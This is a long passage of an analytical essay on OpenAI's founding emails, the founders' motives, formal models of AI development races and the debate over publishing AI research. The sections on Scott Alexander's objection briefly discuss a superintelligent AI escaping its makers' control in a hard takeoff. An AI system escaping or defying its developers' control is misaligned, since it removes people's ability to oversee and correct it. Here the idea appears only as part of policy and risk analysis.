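A few days before the exchange about pay, Musk estimated that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two to three years was probably above 10 per cent but might not be above 50. He seems to have meant something like human-level AI, which DeepMind did not produce by 2019. That alone does not make the forecast wrong, but it was very high for the time. Musk wrote in the same email that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This may be sound advice in business, but a laboratory that follows it will feel pressure to hurry even when its rival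 is well behind.

Sutskever answered more cautiously and gave no odds of his own. He wrote that AI still had several unsolved problems, including how a system could learn without labelled examples and how it could apply what it learned in one task to another. In his view, the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and large clusters of computers helped but mattered less. His view at this stage implied that OpenAI would compete with Google mainly for researchers, which gave it a reason to spend its money on salaries.

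On 25 February Altman told Musk he would need more money than he had planned, because of salaries in the field and how fast Musk wanted to grow. The Verge reports that Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, while Altman would give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million a year. If everyone paid in full, the total would be $105 million, almost exactly the sum that Musk had in November thought too small to announce. The founders may have expected the rest of the billion later, but they were not yet budgeting as if they had it.

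### How the letters became public

The two sides in the lawsuit chose most of these letters, and they had a lot at stake. Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, while OpenAI argued that he was trying to undermine a competitor.

In two emails from November 2015, Musk proposed different structures for OpenAI. In one, he told Altman that the structure did not seem optimal and that they would probably do better with "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with shareholders alongside a charity. OpenAI put this email first in its 2024 post accusing him of having wanted a for-profit. In the other, Musk proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity under American law. That email belongs to the "Freemind"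 exchange, which Musk's side submitted as evidence, according to Digital Today's *OpenAI nearly named Freemind*. Musk had apparently not made up his mind in 2015, though anyone who read only one of the emails would think he had.

OpenAI's lawyers also interpreted Musk's offer of money generously when they alleged in counterclaims that he had pledged $1 billion in donations (OpenAI, 2025). Musk had written to Brockman that OpenAI should announce a $1 billion commitment and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided. That could have meant the whole billion or a small part of it, depending on the other donors. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) in turn accuses Musk's lawyers of quoting snippets from Brockman's private journal out of context. It prints longer extracts, which OpenAI also selected.

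Some passages are still blacked out, including two in Musk's email about DeepMind's odds, one of them at the end. The founders also had much of their important discussion aloud. In their messages they mention telephone calls, a "great call" between Musk and Brockman, and a discussion of governance that Musk wanted to have. They may have argued at length about whether anyone could stop AI, or how Google would react to a competitor, without putting any of it in writing.

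### Four motives

The founders wrote about four concerns, often in the same email. They feared that AI would do great harm through a mistake or careless release. They feared that one company or person would control it. They wanted to be first, or at least to keep up with their rivals. And they needed to attract good researchers. The table covers fifteen published exchanges from May 2015 to March 2016 in which the founders discussed OpenAI's purpose, governance, staff or competitors. An exchange counts once for each concern it mentions, however briefly.

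| Motive | What the founders wrote about | Exchanges, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Attracting, paying and keeping researchers | 12 |
| Fear of concentrated power | Control of AI by one company or person, or the wish to spread it widely | 8 |
| Wish to win | Being first, or matching a rival laboratory | 7 |
| Fear of accidents | Harm from AI itself, or from releasing it | 6 |

These figures are rough, and another reader might classify two or three of the exchanges differently. Recruitment comes first partly because hiring was the founders' daily work. It was not itself a reason to found a laboratory, but it is on the list because it gave the founders a reason to say things they might not otherwise have said. The billion dollars and the neutral tone of the announcement both served to attract researchers, and Sutskever acknowledged in January 2016 that openness did too.

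In 2015 the founders' fear of accidents appears mostly in their plans for governance, namely the second key and the bylaw about releases. Musk also told Altman in November that he believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". From December onwards the founders raised the subject in only two of the fifteen exchanges, once in reply to an outside critic of their plans for openness and once in reply to Wired's fact-checker. The emails of February 2016 are about talent, speed and DeepMind.

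The lawsuit was about money, control and corporate structure, so the lawyers had little reason to look for letters about safety research. The founders may still have cared about safety. In April 2016 Musk told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that OpenAI's goal was safe AGI and that he hoped it was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". But if safety was a first-class requirement, one would expect the founders to mention it when they discussed whom to hire, and Brockman does not mention it in his long email about pay.

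### Concern or ambition

Some critics doubt that people in the industry are sincere when they speak of such dangers. The Observer ran *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology* (Malik, 2024), an essay on what lies beneath existential fears of AI, under a headline accusing technology giants of inciting those fears to evade scrutiny. This accusation does not fit Musk in 2015 very well, because he was writing privately about a laboratory that did not yet exist and that nobody was scrutinising. He offered it his money and his time, even if that left less time for SpaceX and Tesla, and told Altman that if he really believed in the threat, "action should follow belief".

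Altman's motives are harder to judge. In May 2015 he emailed Musk, who was very rich and known to fear both AI and Google's control of it, to propose a project that would need a great deal of money. He could have written the email sincerely, or simply because he had worked out what Musk wanted to hear. Even his co-founders were unsure, and in September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever asked him directly whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

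The evidence that ambition drove the founders is that they put themselves in charge in every version of the plan and wanted to create the first general AI rather than just monitor whoever did. Musk also became less attached to the non-profit once it seemed to slow OpenAI down. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been the wrong choice because people there felt less urgency. But people who wanted only wealth or power would probably not have begun by proposing foundation ownership, a majority of outside governors and pay that did not depend on the product.

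Both concern and ambition probably motivated the founders, and the counterweight argument makes the two hard to separate. Someone who believes that the wrong owner of AGI would be a disaster has a strong reason to build it first, and will then behave much like someone who just wants to win. But a person moved only by concern should take other options more seriously, and ask whether regulation could work, whether DeepMind's founders might be allies against Google, and whether a second laboratory would make the first one hurry. In the published letters, the founders postponed the call for regulation and treated Hassabis as an enemy. They did not discuss whether founding OpenAI would make Google speed up, although on the day they announced it they were already arranging pay rises in response to DeepMind.

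## What formal models say about adding a competitor

Two years before OpenAI was founded, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied whether an extra competitor makes the others less careful. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful.

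With a formal model, we can change one assumption, keep the others fixed, and see whether the counterweight argument still works. We can't use a model to determine whether Google was careless or OpenAI was careful.

### The rules of the race

Each team's skill at building AI, called its capability c, is a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That team's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

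A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds AI, and a team with e = 1 minds a rival's safe success as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 10, that point rarely changes the result, but if μ is close to 0, the team that takes the most risk wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, describes μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

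The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. Real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

### How a lead pays for safety

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ. It would then own an AI that is safe with probability just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

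So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. This is the most caution it can take and still win the race, and it would gain nothing by taking less. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.4 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. If e = 0.5, the leader can choose s = 0.8 and still win. The runner-up would have to lower its own s to 0.4 to overtake, and winning with an AI that has a 40 per cent chance of being safe is worth 0.4 to it, the same as losing (half of 0.8). If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the runner-up could win at just under 0.5, which beats the 0.45 it would get by losing.

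All the teams in the paper share one value of e, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning, but the derivation uses only the runner-up's. In the model, a runner-up that dreads losing makes the leader cut its precautions, however well-meaning the leader is. If the runner-up did not mind losing, the leader could choose total safety however small its lead. This result is awkward for OpenAI, which started behind Google and whose co-chair Musk dreaded a DeepMind victory. The assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter was in effect a promise to reduce its own e to zero, though only towards projects that met its conditions.

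### The effect of entry

If n teams are placed at random between 0 and μ, they divide the range into n + 1 parts of equal average length, so the average lead is μ/(n + 1). When μ = 1 and e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so average safety is 1/3 with two teams, 1/4 with three and 1/6 with five. This agrees with the paper's formula for the risk of disaster, which gives 2/3 with two teams and 3/4 with three.

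The founders expected an unopposed Google to be careless, but the model as it stands implies the opposite. In the model, a team without rivals wins whatever it does, so it chooses perfect safety (s = 1). Google would have done the same if unopposed, and adding OpenAI could only have done harm.

As an illustration, we can add their expectation to the model by hand. If OpenAI's entry turns Google's monopoly into the two-team race above, average safety becomes 1/3. On these numbers, entry helps only if an unopposed Google would have had less than a 1/3 chance of building safe AI.

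The figure of one third is too sensitive to the assumptions to serve as an estimate. Halving e or doubling μ raises average safety with two teams to 58 per cent, so entry helps if Google alone would have been less safe than that. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4 the threshold is 88 per cent, because skill then decides most races and teams gain little by skimping on safety. The result also depends on who counts as a competitor. Facebook was hiring from the same small pool of researchers in 2015. If it was already in the race, OpenAI was the third team, and with μ = e = 1 OpenAI's entry lowered average safety from 1/3 to 1/4.

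These thresholds are for a neutral bystander who cares only whether the AI is safe. The entrant's threshold is different because it also cares who builds the AI. With e = 1, Google's success is worth nothing to the entrant, so it gains by entering even if Google would have been perfectly safe. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, staying out is worth a/2 to the entrant and entering is worth about 0.44, so it prefers to enter whenever a is below about 88 per cent. The bystander wants it to enter only if a is below 58 per cent. When a is between these two thresholds, a team that enters can be sincerely following its own values and still make a disaster more likely.

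The founders could reply that the teams in the model are all alike, whereas OpenAI was supposed to be the careful one. Suppose, then, that the entrant always chooses s = 1 and its rival knows this. With μ = e = 1, the rival always wins. It can be totally safe too if it is ahead, and if it is behind by Δ, it wins by choosing slightly less than 1 − Δ. Average safety is 5/6, so the careful entrant does fairly little damage, but it never builds AI first. With e = 0.5, the rival gives up when it is more than 0.5 behind, and the entrant wins one race in eight.

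I find this part of the counterweight argument the hardest to defend within the model. The argument requires a group that is more careful than the leader, stays careful under pressure and still has a good chance of winning. In the model, such a group can exist if μ is large, if the group is far ahead, or if its rivals do not much mind losing. OpenAI in 2015 was not far ahead, and its founders saw Google as a determined opponent.

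### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model of the race for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even their own. They thought the second case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

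| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% safe | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Only its own | 33% | 25% | 44% | 38% |
| Everyone's | 33% | 25% | 58% | 47% |

The risk of disaster is lowest in every case when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameters. With e = 0.5 in the table, knowing everyone's is safer. With e = 1 and μ = 4 it is much more dangerous, with a 23 per cent risk of disaster against 8 per cent. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, but weak teams seldom win. Teams that know everyone's capability take risks when the race is close,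 which happens more often than a weak team winning.

The same reasoning explains the one case in the paper where adding a competitor reduces the risk. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak team will win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent. Adding a competitor therefore does not always increase the risk in the model, though this result does not justify an entrant breaking up a safe monopoly.

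OpenAI promised to publish its research, which would reveal something about its capability to rivals. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) gives some reason to worry about such disclosure when enmity is high, though it also notes that secrecy can make trust harder to build and agreements harder to reach. Bostrom later analysed openness in AI development separately.

### Luck and the team close behind

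In the 2013 model, the team with the best score always wins, which seems unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. Their parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the better score wins. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 per cent of the time at m = 6 and about 52 per cent at m = 1. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model gives the same formula for the leader's safety as the 2013 one.

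Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because competitors gain little by sacrificing safety for a lead that may not count. Luck also changes the result about information. In a worked case with high enmity, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, the benefit of a competitor learning that it is hopelessly behind and giving up outweighs the danger of it learning that the race is close.

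Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still searching among many ideas and high once they are improving on something that works. Sutskever's letters suggest that AI research began to make this change soon after OpenAI was founded. In early 2016 he emphasized missing ideas, but by June 2017 he was emphasizing large, fast experiments. If he was right, the pressure to cut corners was growing as OpenAI established itself as a competitor, and a reasonable judgement in 2015 about whether to enter could have been out of date two years later.

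Their other change is less favorable to entrants. It lets the loser cause a disaster too, by testing dangerous systems, whereas in the 2013 model only the winner can. Each side then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions. For example, two teams with μ = e = 1, no luck and no knowledge of their capabilities choose s = 0.5 if only the winner's precautions count, and 0.25 if both sides' count equally.

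Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race that unfolds over time in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft they describe as preliminary. Two states learn about a technology at unpredictable moments. In each period they can deploy it, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or wait. When enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning, that state waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up, much as in the 2013 result. But when enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it gambles, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

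So a close race can be safer than one with a frustrated team not far behind. OpenAI may have been such a team in its first months, or it may have been too far back to be dangerous. We can't tell from the model which is true, but in the model an entrant's distance from the leader matters as much as its intentions.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the worry about teams that fall behind. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so appetite for risk does not fully explain their behaviour. People playing a game have much less to lose than a laboratory or the public, so this is evidence about a human tendency, not about any company.

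Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because competitors then deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they can whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, an equilibrium exists in which neither does so. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that good safety work will offset the harm of racing.

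### The time left for safety research

Like Altman's first email to Musk, the 2013 model leaves out when AI will arrive. Its teams give up safety to get ahead, but their race never makes AI arrive sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which the arrival date matters. A developer has a safety range, the level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Safety research extends the range, and AI research advances the frontier. The developer is safe only while its range is ahead of its frontier, and if the frontier is about to overtake the range, somebody has to hold back.

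Racing does damage here by making developers less willing to hold back and by shortening the time they spend at each level of capability, when they could be using the AI systems they already have to study safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar case about the United States and China, and adds that racing encourages secrecy and so makes public debate harder. This need not conflict with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest, because that finding is about what rivals know of each other's progress. Rivals may behave better if they cannot measure each other's lead, but the public still needs to know what risks the rivals are taking.

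The figure of 1/3 leaves out another way a new entrant can do harm, which is by shortening the time before AI arrives. An entrant could make the eventual winner more careful and still do harm if it brought AI forward by several years that safety researchers needed. This objection to the counterweight argument is much weaker if AI would have arrived at about the same date whatever OpenAI did.

### Whether competitors can agree to be careful

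A Nash equilibrium assumes that competitors cannot bind themselves to do better. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, examines when competitors can make such commitments. It treats safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care.

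In their analysis, a company either cooperates, by developing AI responsibly, or defects. Its best choice depends on four payoffs and on how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the defector gets 3. A company should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above 1/2. If a law or a lawsuit reduces the defector's 3 to 2, the threshold falls to 1/3. If the defector gets 5 instead, defecting is better in a single round whatever the rival does, although companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate.

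Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit by being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive. This counts against the decision by OpenAI's founders to postpone their call for regulation, because if regulation makes competition safe, it would have been better to have it before adding a competitor.

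The models also explicitly assume that being first brings a great advantage and that the race has a finishing line. Either assumption may be wrong, since latecomers can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and the race may never end, so that the leader has to keep working to stay ahead. If either is wrong, there is less reason to race and less reason to fear a race. The founders' case for entry would also be weaker, because much of their alarm about Google depended on the first AGI being decisive.

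Competitors can also bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an enforcer, depending on how far ahead the leader is. Musk and Hassabis had been on speaking terms, and Musk had sat on DeepMind's ethics board, so some bargain over access and oversight was conceivable in 2015. It is less clear that Google would have honoured it, given what became of the board.

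### Talk of a race

Competitors act on their beliefs about each other, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and expected it to have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Musk's preference for overestimating competitors invited the same mistake.

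*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of describing AI development as a race. It accepts that this language reflects real changes, including competition between companies for a small number of researchers. But it warns that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely, and it looks for descriptions that would encourage collaboration instead. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, gave a similar warning about governments. It considered a country falling behind less of a danger than everyone rushing out unsafe systems for fear of falling behind.

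More recent critics think some companies have promoted the idea of an AI race because it suits them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology firms emphasizing competition with China in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen doing the same in an essay against AI safety regulation. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that describing AI development as a race for supremacy obscures the political and economic conditions that shape the technology.

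This criticism applies only partly to OpenAI's founders. They spoke of rivalry mostly in private, so they were not using the idea of a race to win over voters or officials, and they did not invent the competition for researchers. But they seem to have assumed that this competition was also a race to AGI, with a winner, and that DeepMind was close enough to winning to justify joining in.

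## What was promised about open research, and why

OpenAI's founders promised to share their work even though they believed they were in a race, which gave them an obvious reason to keep their methods secret. Their promise was guarded in the legal papers, warmer in the announcement, and broadest when they talked to a journalist.

### The wording of the promises

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally created it, in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the launch. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a bundle of papers the non-profit submitted to California's charity regulator, includes a copy. In the certificate, OpenAI gave its purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and added that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This wording required OpenAI only to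 try, and because nobody defined "applicable", the directors could decide when it applied.

In its announcement, OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish, which still allowed it to hold back a particular result. It also promised to share any patents, without exceptions, but that was an easy promise for a laboratory that had barely started.

Altman went much further in an interview he and Musk gave the journalist Steven Levy about the launch. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post by Scott Alexander, quotes it at length. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone instead of just by Google. He told Levy that "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone", and allowed no exceptions like the one in the certificate. People who adapted the work would not have to share their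 changes.

OpenAI may have removed the announcement's most important qualification, the word "safely", within a week of launch. The word appears in the copy that Conn reproduced on launch day. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) still included it on 12 December when quoting the sentence about distributing AI from OpenAI's website. Alexander quoted the sentence without it on 17 December. He could have dropped the word himself, but his version matches OpenAI's current page exactly, so it is more likely that OpenAI had already edited the page. Nobody has explained the change, which may have been stylistic, since "as is possible safely" is clumsy English. Fortune (2026) reported that "safely" had also disappeared from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings.

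In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It gave no other reason for publishing less, so the clause does not justify withholding research merely to protect a product.

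| Date | Statement | Commitment | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | To "seek to" open-source technology "when applicable" | Legally binding, but loosely worded |
| 11 December 2015 | Public announcement | To encourage publication and share any patents | Statement of intent |
| December 2015 | Altman's interview with Levy | To make everything available to everyone | Spoken remark |
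| August 2017 | California registration form | None, though OpenAI "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities" | Description of its activities, signed under penalty of perjury |
| April 2018 | Charter | To provide public goods, which for now include most of its research | Statement of principles |

Only the certificate binds OpenAI as a matter of charity law. In an agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) claimed primary responsibility for ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure, argued that acting against the certificate would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. That argument is stronger for the clauses that dedicate OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to its stated purposes and rule out private gain, which are flat prohibitions,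 than for the sentence about open source. To enforce that sentence, a regulator would have to prove that OpenAI had not even tried to open source its technology, or that it had been wrong to find openness inapplicable. Under the bylaws, the corporation's members voted on any change to the certificate, and the directors were its only members.

The other statements still matter because they may help a court decide what purpose donors had in mind, and because they are what most researchers and members of the public read. But people who say OpenAI broke a promise of openness are usually relying on Altman's interview or the company's name, not on a legal obligation.

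### Why the founders wanted openness

The founders most often justified openness by saying that it would spread power. Musk told Levy that one school of thought favoured many AIs and another a small number, and that "probably many is good". In a comment written for the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd in April 2016, he said that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

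Levy asked what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used OpenAI's work. Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that humanity keeps its villains in check because most people are good, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, which might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands with nothing to counteract it. Like Brockman's version of the argument, this depends on the many AIs being roughly equal. Publishing methods does not make them equal, because two groups can run the same method and get very different systems if one has a thousand times more compute.

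Openness also helped OpenAI hire. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and OpenAI could not match what Google and Facebook paid. The founders did not mention this reason in the announcement, though Musk had told Altman privately that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent.

Of their reasons for openness, the founders argued least for public trust. Musk wanted the public to root for OpenAI, and Altman told Levy that a laboratory without shareholders could concentrate on what was best for humanity. Outsiders can check that claim only if they can see what the laboratory is doing. In its California registration, OpenAI said it hoped to build AI as part of a larger community. Altman later gave a more competitive reason for openness in an October 2022 email to the board, which Willison (2026) quotes. He wrote that releasing a small language model would make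 it harder for new rivals to get funded.

These reasons support different policies. To earn trust, a laboratory might need to publish its plans and safety tests but not its code. To attract researchers, it needs to let them publish for as long as it is hiring. To spread power, openness matters most once a powerful system is finished, because that system gives its owner far more power than an early paper does. In 2015, publishing everything served all of these aims, so the founders did not have to choose between the policies.

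### Alexander's objection

Alexander argued six days after the launch that openness would make AI more dangerous. He drew on *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI far more capable than people, and replaced Dr. Evil with two other builders. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, so he will test his AI until he is confident in it. Dr. Amoral does not worry about this and wants to finish first.

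1. It takes longer to build an AI and test it for years than to build one without testing, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race.
2. Dr. Good can win only if the race is unfair, for example because the best researchers understand the danger and join him.
3. Suppose they do, and his team discovers the basic principles of AI but waits to build a full system until it has done the safety work. If the team publishes those principles in the meantime, Dr. Amoral can download them and build the system at once.
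4. When everyone has the research, therefore, the most careless person able to use it decides how fast AI arrives.

How bad this is depends on how quickly AI improves. Alexander worried about a hard takeoff, in which AI rises from roughly human-level to far greater ability so fast that there is little time to correct mistakes. In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics and begun to build a ring around the sun. If AI improves slowly, many systems of similar ability will probably exist together, and people can adjust them until they cooperate. Alexander thought OpenAI's plan made the most sense in that case. In a hard takeoff, there would not be enough time for the many roughly equal AIs that Altman described to develop.

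It also depends on the control problem, the difficulty of making a powerful AI do what its makers intend. Levy, Musk and Altman had all talked about who would "use" a superhuman AI, and Alexander doubted that anyone could. He wrote that if Dr. Evil turned out to have usable control over the first superintelligence, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because much worse outcomes were likely. An AI that behaves well when it is as intelligent as a cow may behave differently once it is smarter than people. Its makers would need a lot of time to prepare for that, and publishing their research would take that time away.

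Alexander then asked what the founders feared enough to accept this risk. He thought that if one company came to dominate AI, competitors might overtake it, as Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft, or a government might break it up. A company could become stronger than a government only if its AI improved too fast for the government to react, and in such a hard takeoff openness would fail anyway. If a fast-improving AI did stay obedient, Dr. Evil would be a real danger, which is a reason not to give him the research.

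The argument is valid, and its weak point is the assumption of a hard takeoff. Alexander's evidence was that evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with sharp spears, but hominids took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. They did that mainly by accumulating knowledge over many generations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fast intelligence itself can grow. He also suggested that once researchers had a cow-level AI, they might reach human level just by simulating more neurons. That may be right, but it would require buying more computers.

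Hibbard (2016) took up this last point in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources. He wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret projects of that size. If he was right, Dr. Amoral would have to be a large company or a government rather than anyone with an internet connection, and there are few enough large companies and governments for the public to watch. His argument answers the fear of a lone fanatic well but does little to address the concern of OpenAI's founders, because the careless builder they had in mind was Google, which had more computers than anyone. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, argued in 2018 that openness helped Google.

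### The emails of January 2016

The founders read Alexander's post. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted emailed Musk a link to it, said that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour.

He did not dispute the argument. If a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind, though he added that this person would need an overwhelming amount of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open once AI was nearer. The "open" in its name meant to him that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right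 strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024 as evidence that he had accepted that it would become less open.

Sutskever's answer is reasonable for 2016. He thought the field still lacked key ideas, so the papers OpenAI could publish that year were unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous system. It is a weaker reply to Alexander. A laboratory that plans to stop publishing when AI is close has to recognise that moment, and in a hard takeoff it would have little warning. It also cannot take back what it has already published. Publishing may also do harm years before anyone has a dangerous system to withhold. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a later critique that builds on Alexander's, argues that by sharing its results OpenAI was making it easier for others to become close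 competitors to DeepMind, some of them perhaps less committed to safety.

The reply also conflicts with the founders' main public reason for openness, which was to stop any one group from controlling powerful AI. A laboratory that shares its early work and withholds its late work keeps for itself the systems that would give it power. Sutskever's plan makes sense if safety matters more than spreading power in the late stages of development, which is a defensible view and close to Alexander's. But the plan requires everyone else to trust OpenAI with power that the founders did not trust Google to hold.

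His definition of "open" was also so broad that a company could publish nothing, sell its AI to anyone, and still say that everyone was benefiting from it.

Brockman made a more generous promise in March 2016, in draft answers for Wired's fact-checker that he sent to Musk. He wrote that OpenAI would always take the action likely to benefit the world most. In the short term that meant giving away its research, but later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". In every case OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research". Musk answered, "Sounds good". Brockman's wording allows OpenAI to delay sharing something dangerous, while Sutskever's allows it to keep the science to itself. Both men promised to share the benefits, but Brockman's promise to give them away rules out charging for them, among other things that Sutskever's wording would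 permit.

### The missing safeguard

Alexander ended his post by hoping that OpenAI's leaders would "have a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". The rule on board consent in the November 2015 email, which OpenAI later published, was their plan for such a process.

OpenAI's bylaws, which took effect two days after Sutskever's email, contain no such rule. They cover the usual business of a small charity, including meetings, officers, pay and grants. The board had ultimate authority over everything OpenAI did, so it could have forbidden a release it knew about, but the bylaws did not require researchers or officers to ask it first.

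OpenAI may have put the rule somewhere else, such as the employment contracts, where Altman also meant to mention it. Or the founders may have decided that a new laboratory had nothing dangerous to release. Either way, the promise Altman made to Musk in November was more specific than the legal text of January. Altman had also planned a board of five directors, but the registration form of August 2017 lists only Altman, Musk and OpenAI's president, Christopher Clark.

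### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

Krakovna (2016) observed in *Clopen AI* that by the summer of 2016, people working on AI safety disagreed about openness. Many feared that the power to create AGI would be concentrated in a few hands. Krakovna asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, a more useful question than whether AI should be open at all.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) gave the fullest answer. He separated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a laboratory can share some of these and withhold others. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, because more people can use a published method, and one person's use of it doesn't prevent anyone else's.

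Whether openness is desirable in the long term is harder to judge, partly because it depends on whose interests count. Openness probably makes advanced AI arrive sooner. People alive today may gain a lot from that, since many of them would otherwise die before they could benefit from it. If future generations count equally, a delay of a few years matters very little compared with whether AI goes well at all.

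Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good on either view. He was more worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capability, which he warned could intensify competition around the time advanced AI arrives, so that a developer might be unable to take precautions and still win. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) highlighted this warning.

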